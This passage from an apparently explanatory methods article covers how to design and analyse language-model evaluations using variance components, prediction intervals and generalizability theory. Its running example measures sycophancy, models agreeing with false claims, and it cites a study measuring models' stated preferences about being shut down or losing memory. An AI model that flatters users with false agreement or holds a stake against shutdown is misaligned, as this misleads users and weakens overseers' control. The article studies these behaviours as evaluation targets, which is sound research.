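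In the invented evaluation, the persona can change how often a language model agrees, but the correct answer about Sydney is the same for everyone. When the user asks for personal advice, the persona can also change what counts as a bad response. The grader therefore needs the user's profile even if the language model never receives it.

A second experiment tested whether users could solve the problem by describing themselves in the prompt. Including up to five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score without a profile. The result was similar whether the facts were the ones users said they would mention or the ones professionals considered most relevant, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily.

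Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the grader against expert judgments, and the profiles were not a representative sample of users. Their results show that a score for a generic user can hide risk, but they do not show how many real users face that risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) also found differences between users when assistants used personal history. The largest increase in unsafe responses was for a user who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support.

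Risk varies between prompts too, and some bad responses are too rare for five repeats to reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open language models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each model. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 samples each, 74.0% had produced at least one. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

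The 74.0% is not the rate at which users would receive harmful responses, because a request with only a 1 in 10,000 probability of a harmful response still has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. To predict the number of harmful responses in deployment, an evaluator needs to know this probability for each request and how often users make the request. Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities with importance sampling, a statistical method for rare events that required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition.

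They then estimated the probability of a harmful response for 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. Ordinary rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will experience.

They also used the distribution of probabilities to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests have a probability at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is:

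1 − Fⁿ

For example, if F is 99% and there are 200 new requests, the chance is 87%. The predictions worked well on data that Angell and colleagues had held out. But the researchers split the rewrites at random, so almost every original request had versions in both the held-out data and the remaining data. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than predictions about new kinds of request.

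### The next language model

A confidence interval for an average effect shows how precisely the evaluator knows that average. It does not show how far a single new language model might be from it. That requires a prediction interval, which includes the variance of the effect between language models:

estimated effect ± t × √(standard error² + variance between language models)

Here t is a multiplier from the t distribution. In the invented evaluation, the instruction lowers agreement by 10 percentage points on average. The squared standard error is 0.000623, and the variance of the effect between language models is 0.002. With five language models, there are 4 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval for the fall is:

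0.10 ± 2.78 × √(0.000623 + 0.002) = 0.10 ± 0.14

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a fall of 15.6 points to a fall of 4.4. The prediction interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the instruction helps on average, but not that it will help the next language model. The formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* uses one fewer degree of freedom, which widens the prediction interval to run from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 6.

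Testing more language models narrows the prediction interval, but only to a limited extent. With 100 language models and the same variance between them, the interval would run from a fall of about 19 points to a fall of about 1 point. Adding more would barely narrow it, because the remaining width mostly reflects real differences between language models.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials from different settings. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give the example of seven trials of topical steroids for nasal polyps. The steroids changed symptom scores by an average of −0.51 on a standardized scale. The confidence interval (−0.96 to −0.07) indicated a benefit, but the prediction interval (−1.60 to 0.58) also included harm. They also examined 479 statistically significant meta-analyses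 in which the estimated effect varied between trials. The prediction interval included a null effect in 72.4% of them, and in 20.3% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

In another 441 statistically significant meta-analyses, the estimated variation between trials was zero. When IntHout and colleagues assumed a small amount of variation instead, 74.6% of the prediction intervals included the null value. An evaluator whose regression estimates zero variance between five language models should likewise recompute the prediction interval assuming a small variance.

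A probability can be easier to use than an interval. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies in which a treatment would bring a meaningful benefit or harm. By this calculation, the instruction in the invented evaluation has about a 6% chance of failing to reduce agreement in the next language model.

That figure depends on the effects being normally distributed and on a variance that is very uncertain with only five language models. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when prediction intervals have the right coverage on average. If the five happen to respond alike, the interval could be much too narrow. The next language model may also not be exchangeable with those tested. Lin recommends limiting claims to the versions and dates tested.

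A prediction interval is most useful for decisions that developers must make before the next language model exists, such as whether to rely on the instruction as a standard safeguard. Once that model is available, rerunning the evaluation on it will give a more reliable answer.

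## How should a fixed budget be divided among items, personas, models and repeats?

An evaluator with a budget of 10,000 responses could use 40 items, 10 personas, five language models and five repeats, as in the invented evaluation. The same budget would cover 100 items and 20 personas with the same five models and a single repeat. The better choice depends on the variance components, which the evaluator can estimate from a small pilot.

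Lee Cronbach and colleagues worked out the method in a 1972 book on psychological measurement and called it generalizability theory. Researchers used it to choose how many raters, tasks and occasions a test needed. A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates a variance component for each factor and combination of factors. A decision study, or D-study, then puts those components into the formula for the variance of a mean, varying the number of levels of each factor, to predict the error of designs that nobody has run. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the method to human and AI raters of a Chinese language exam.

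This is a decision study for the invented evaluation in one condition. The columns show the standard errors of the overall rate when all three factors are random, the average for these five language models, and the difference between models A and B.

| Design | Responses | All factors random | These five models | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
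| 10 repeats instead of 5 | 20,000 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 20 personas instead of 10 | 20,000 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 80 items instead of 40 | 20,000 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 10 language models instead of 5 | 20,000 | 0.039 | (a different question) | 0.032 |
| 100 items, 20 personas, 1 repeat | 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

Doubling the number of repeats barely improves precision. Doubling the number of language models helps most with a claim about language models in general, but does not make the comparison between A and B more precise. The last design uses no more responses than the original and cuts the standard error for the five models by a third.

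With a fixed number of item–persona combinations, the error is smallest when items and personas contribute equally to it. Here the item variance component is five times the persona component (0.020 against 0.004), so the evaluator needs five times as many items as personas, hence 100 items and 20 personas.

That calculation ignores the cost of writing items. If writing and checking an item costs as much as 50 responses, and personas are free, the original design costs the equivalent of 12,000 responses. The same sum would pay for 100 items, 14 personas and one repeat, and the standard error for the five models would be 0.024 instead of 0.032.

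A pilot's estimates are rough, but the choice of design tolerates a fair amount of error. If a pilot with ten personas estimates the persona variance component at 0.004, the true value could easily be 0.013. The best split would then be about 55 items and 36 personas, with a standard error of 0.028. The split based on the pilot's estimate, 100 items and 20 personas, would have a standard error of 0.030.

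### Two reliability coefficients

Generalizability theory also has two coefficients for judging how well an evaluation tells things apart. The analyst first names the object of measurement, which might be language models, items or personas. The coefficients are:

generalizability coefficient = V(object) / [V(object) + relative error variance]

dependability coefficient = V(object) / [V(object) + absolute error variance]

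Relative error includes only the variance that can change the ranking of the objects. If the objects are language models, it consists of the item × language model and persona × language model components and the noise between repeats, each divided by its number of levels. Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all the language models' scores together, such as an unusually convincing set of claims.

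In the invented evaluation, the variance between language models is 0.006, the relative error variance is 0.00051 and the absolute error variance is 0.00141. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 0.92 and the dependability coefficient 0.81. The evaluation is more reliable for comparing how sycophantic language models are than for judging whether a model's rate is below a fixed limit.

Both coefficients depend on how much the objects differ. If the variance between the language models were 0.001, the generalizability coefficient would fall to 0.66, even if every rate were measured just as precisely. An evaluator who wants to estimate an average rate should therefore plan with the standard error.

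The formula also needs variance components that the G-study has estimated separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, gives a formula for deciding whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. This formula treats variation between prompts differently from variation in how models respond to them. But the reported components come from a regression with a single random effect for each combination of model and prompt, which cannot separate the two.

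### When more repeats stop helping

Miller gives a simple way to see the limit. If a language model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score is:

(variance between questions + noise between repeats / K) / number of questions

More repeats shrink only the second term, the variance between repeated answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the variance between questions 1/12 and the variance between repeated answers 1/6. Compared with one repeat, two cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many repeats are used.

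The same limit appears in the number of questions needed to compare two language models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and the σ² terms are the noise in each model's answers. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With 198 questions and Miller's other assumptions, going from one repeat to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take 969 questions even if the answers had no noise.

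Personas can partly substitute for repeats in a crossed evaluation. Even with a single repeat, language model A answers each item ten times, once for each persona. The noise in an item's average is then 0.0116, well below the variance of 0.030 between items for that model.

Lowering the sampling temperature is not a substitute for repeats. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats cannot reduce that variance.

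Repeats are still worthwhile when the question is about a particular prompt, or about a harmful response that occurs once in a thousand attempts. They are also the only way to separate noise from the most complex interaction in the design.

### A ceiling on power

Psychologists know the same limit as a ceiling on statistical power. In a crossed experiment, the chance of detecting a real effect usually levels off before it gets close to 100%, however many participants are added. The maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low when there are few of them.

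Suppose language models agree with false medical claims 10 percentage points more often than with false geographical ones, and the evaluator has 20 claims of each kind. With the five language models fixed, the evaluation has about a 56% chance of finding a significant difference. Unlimited personas and repeats would raise that chance to 57%, while using 40 claims of each kind would raise it to 84%.

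*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* is relevant to anyone who reruns a published evaluation. It argues that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli, and that it often needs more of them than the original study did.

### Total evaluation error

Messing has built the most complete version of this approach for language models, under the name "total evaluation error". The regression is:

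score = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + model + (item × wording) + (item × temperature) + (wording × temperature) + (item × model) + (wording × model) + cell error + repeat

"Model" means the language model under test or, when language models grade the evaluation, the judge. Cell error includes the more complex interactions. Items and wordings are random factors, while temperature and model are fixed, because evaluators choose judges deliberately.

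In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the naive interval's coverage fell to 78% as the number of comparisons grew, while Messing's interval contained the target at least 95% of the time. The target was the average of three judges and five wordings. Messing's interval was too wide for this target because it also allows for judges and wordings outside the experiment.

Averaging over three judges and five wordings also brought the verdicts closer to human votes, matching them in 72.5% of comparisons, against 67.0% for a single judge. It also reduced the advantage a developer would gain by secretly testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best, from about 56 Elo points on the leaderboard with one judge and wording to 32 with the averaged scores.

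The safety application used AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four language models, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the item × judge interaction 16.7%, and the wording × judge interaction 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category made up 20.8%, and repeats less than 0.5%. When any one judge was left out, the combined share of the judge terms stayed between 68% and 83%. The 43.8% is a rough figure because three judges are too few to estimate well how much judges vary in general.

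Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs:

| Design | Cost compared with the usual design | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 141 items, one wording, one judge, no repeats | 1 | (baseline) |
| Fewer items, more judges | 1 | 9% lower |
| 141 items, three wordings, three judges, no repeats | 9 times | 49% lower |
| 141 items, five wordings, three judges, eight repeats | 120 times | a further 5% lower |

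The results were quite different for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average, and the three terms involving wording made up only 2.7%. Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design based on a decision study. Asking as many questions as possible once each did well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. The decision-study design added new wordings at that point, and with large budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

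MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work, as the paper discloses. The finding about judges is not favourable to the organization's benchmark, though, and the evidence for preferring items or judges to repeats is arithmetic that anyone can check with their own variance components.

### Spreading responses over wordings and language models

Kishore makes the same case in a tutorial for language researchers. All its data are simulated, so its percentages illustrate the method and are not findings about real models. In the example, three language models rate 120 requests with four wordings of the instructions and five repeats. The requests were written by learners of English.

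Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.93. But a single rating has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74, because other models and wordings would rank the requests differently.

| Wordings × models × repeats | Ratings per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
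| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models beat five repeats of one configuration by a wide margin.

The tutorial's most useful warning is that the coefficients can miss a bias shared by all the models. Kishore designed the simulation so that the language models, but not the human raters, rated requests higher for being longer. Because every model shared this bias, it counted as real variation between requests and raised the coefficients. The averaged ratings also passed the usual tests of agreement with humans. The problem appeared only in a direct test of whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with request length.

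*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports a decision study on real data. The study used five prompt formats, or instruments, to ask language models how they felt about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The object of measurement was a model's pattern of preferences across the outcomes. With five instruments and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

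Even that may be optimistic, because the instruments fell into groups of similar formats. Asking a model to choose and asking it to predict its own choice gave almost identical patterns (a correlation of 0.99), while choices and one of the rating scales correlated at −0.29. Thirty more variations on the same two or three formats would add less than the formula predicts.

Hung found that 87.6% of model-specific variation changed with the instrument. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, the average share was still 27.8%, because the instruments were not equally precise. Without the simulations, a reader might have taken a share of 30% as evidence of an effect.

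### Why published decompositions disagree

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats each. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate teaching from lesson transcripts, with three prompts. They analysed the squared gap between the ratings and a measure of how much the teachers' pupils learned.

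| Study | Outcome | Largest shares of the variance | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haase and colleagues | Originality of ideas | Language model 41%, prompt 36% | 11% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | Language model 51% | 34% |
| *Stable Personas* | Self-reported ADHD symptoms | Persona 92% | 7% |
| Hung | Preference for an outcome | Instrument × outcome 30% | 31% |
| Hardy and Kim | Squared error of ratings | Model × rubric item × transcript 19% | Not separable |
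| Messing | Safety verdict (average) | Judge 44% | Under 0.5% |
| Messing | Exam accuracy (average) | Question about 80% | Under 0.5% |

The share of variance that prompts explain depends partly on the outcome measured. In the creative task, prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but 4% in the number of ideas, across the same responses. Several of the prompts asked for unusual ideas, and none was designed to change how many ideas the model produced.

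The choice of levels matters as much, because an evaluator can make any component larger by choosing more extreme levels. The personas in *Stable Personas* differed widely in the symptoms that the study measured, so they were almost certain to dominate the variance. If the ten personas in the invented evaluation had twice the spread, their component would rise from 0.004 to 0.016, and their share of the variance of a single response would rise from 2.5% to 9%.

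A single bad level can have the same effect. Messing tried a fifth wording for the exam questions that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they reached a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing reasonably excluded this wording because it no longer posed the same task, so the 2.7% applies only to competent wordings, not to any wording a careless evaluator might write.

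The creative task used only a plastic bottle, so it has no item component, and any effect specific to plastic bottles is included in the other shares. In Hardy and Kim's study, language models and prompts had small shares on their own (7% and 2%) but large shares in combination with particular transcripts. Searching for the best model or prompt would therefore bring little reliable improvement. With only three prompts, however, the interval for the prompt share ran from 0 to 58%.

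Hardy and Kim also had one response per combination, so 24% of the variance could be either noise or the interaction of all four factors. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring with 14,400 scores, has the same limitation.

Finally, the percentages refer to different totals. Messing's are shares of the variance of an average, to which repeats contribute almost nothing, while the others are shares of the variance of a single score. Comparing 44% for judges with 41% for language models in the creative task would therefore be meaningless. Published shares are a poor substitute for a pilot, though the variances behind them can help an evaluator plan one.

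### Leaving out some of the combinations

Complete crossing requires many more responses as the number of items, personas or models grows. With 200 items, 50 personas and five language models, a single repeat would take 50,000 responses. Giving each item to only ten of the personas reduces the total to 10,000. The standard error for the five language models would then be 0.015, compared with 0.021 for a complete design that uses the same number of responses on 100 items and 20 personas.

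The assignment of personas to items has to be balanced. One way is to shuffle both lists and give the first item personas 1 to 10, the second item personas 2 to 11 and so on, returning to the start after persona 50. Each persona then meets 40 items, and the overlapping sets connect all the items. Five separate blocks, each with its own 40 items and 10 personas, would use the same number of responses, but the evaluator could not tell whether a block had more agreeable personas or more convincing claims. All the language models should get the same combinations in both conditions, so that the comparisons stay paired.

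Unplanned gaps are more harmful because they are seldom random. In Kishore's simulation, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001. Hung started with eight language models, but Claude gave usable answers to 63% of the scored questions and Hermes to 37%, partly because Claude often refused and Hermes often produced malformed or truncated output. Hung's method of estimating the variance components required a score in every cell, so the main analysis dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama. A mixed-effects regression could have kept them, but its results would still have depended on assumptions about the missing answers.

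Hung ran the first repeat of every combination before starting the second. If the money had run out, the study would have lost whole repeats, the least damaging loss, and the design would have stayed balanced. Alternating the conditions within each repeat also protects against a silent update by the provider, which would then affect both conditions equally.

### The judge as another factor

The invented evaluation has only one grader, so the variance between graders can't be estimated from it. If equally acceptable graders differed in their overall rate of "agrees" verdicts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error for the five fixed language models would rise from 0.032 to 0.044. In the larger incomplete design, the choice of grader would account for 81% of the variance, and most of the money spent on new items would be wasted.

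Using three judges would reduce the original design's standard error to 0.036. Adding judges is relatively cheap because they can score the same responses, so the tested models need not run again. Every judge should score every language model, since a judge that favours one developer's style would distort the comparison between A and B. Messing's decomposition does not include this interaction between judge and model.

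Agreement between judges can change within an evaluation. In *Stable Personas*, the correlation between three judges' ratings was 0.83 after six turns of conversation and 0.69 after 18. A pilot with short conversations would underestimate how many judges the long ones need.

Adding judges does not remove an error that they all share. When Hardy and Kim combined several language models' ratings of teaching, the combined ratings often tracked pupils' learning less well than individual models did. The errors were fairly consistent across models and prompts, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.66. AILuminate has since moved from several evaluators to a single deterministic one, which removes disagreement but not necessarily error. Researchers need a sample of human labels to find out how accurate their judges are.

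### What to decide and report

Hung recorded the main analysis rules in the study's repository before collecting data. The rules covered which estimate would be the headline, how to treat empty cells and truncated answers, and which language models could be included. A result within the range of the simulated studies that had no instrument effect would count as null. Recording the rules in advance limited the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results, although, as Hung acknowledges, the repository was not an independent registry.

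Requiring each language model to engage with at least half of 50 test prompts worked less well. All eight models passed, but three later had too many gaps for the main analysis. A screening test should use the same output format, length limit and grading as the full run, and check for usable answers as well as refusals.

For a crossed behavioural evaluation, the plan should also specify the object of measurement, the size of effect that would matter, and the exact wordings, with evidence that they mean the same thing. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm this, and using six to ten wordings if the evaluator wants a stable estimate of how much wording matters. If the evaluator will use the pilot to choose the design, the plan should list the designs considered and what each would cost.

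The report should give every variance component with an interval, in its original units as well as in percentages. A reader can use the components to carry out a decision study for a different purpose, but if the report gave only percentages of the variance of an average, the reader would first have to work out how many levels of each factor the original evaluator used. Like Hung, the evaluator should name every negative variance estimate that the analysis replaced with zero. The report should also give the rate of unusable responses for each language model and condition, since an overall rate of 5% can hide the fact that a third of one model's responses were unusable.
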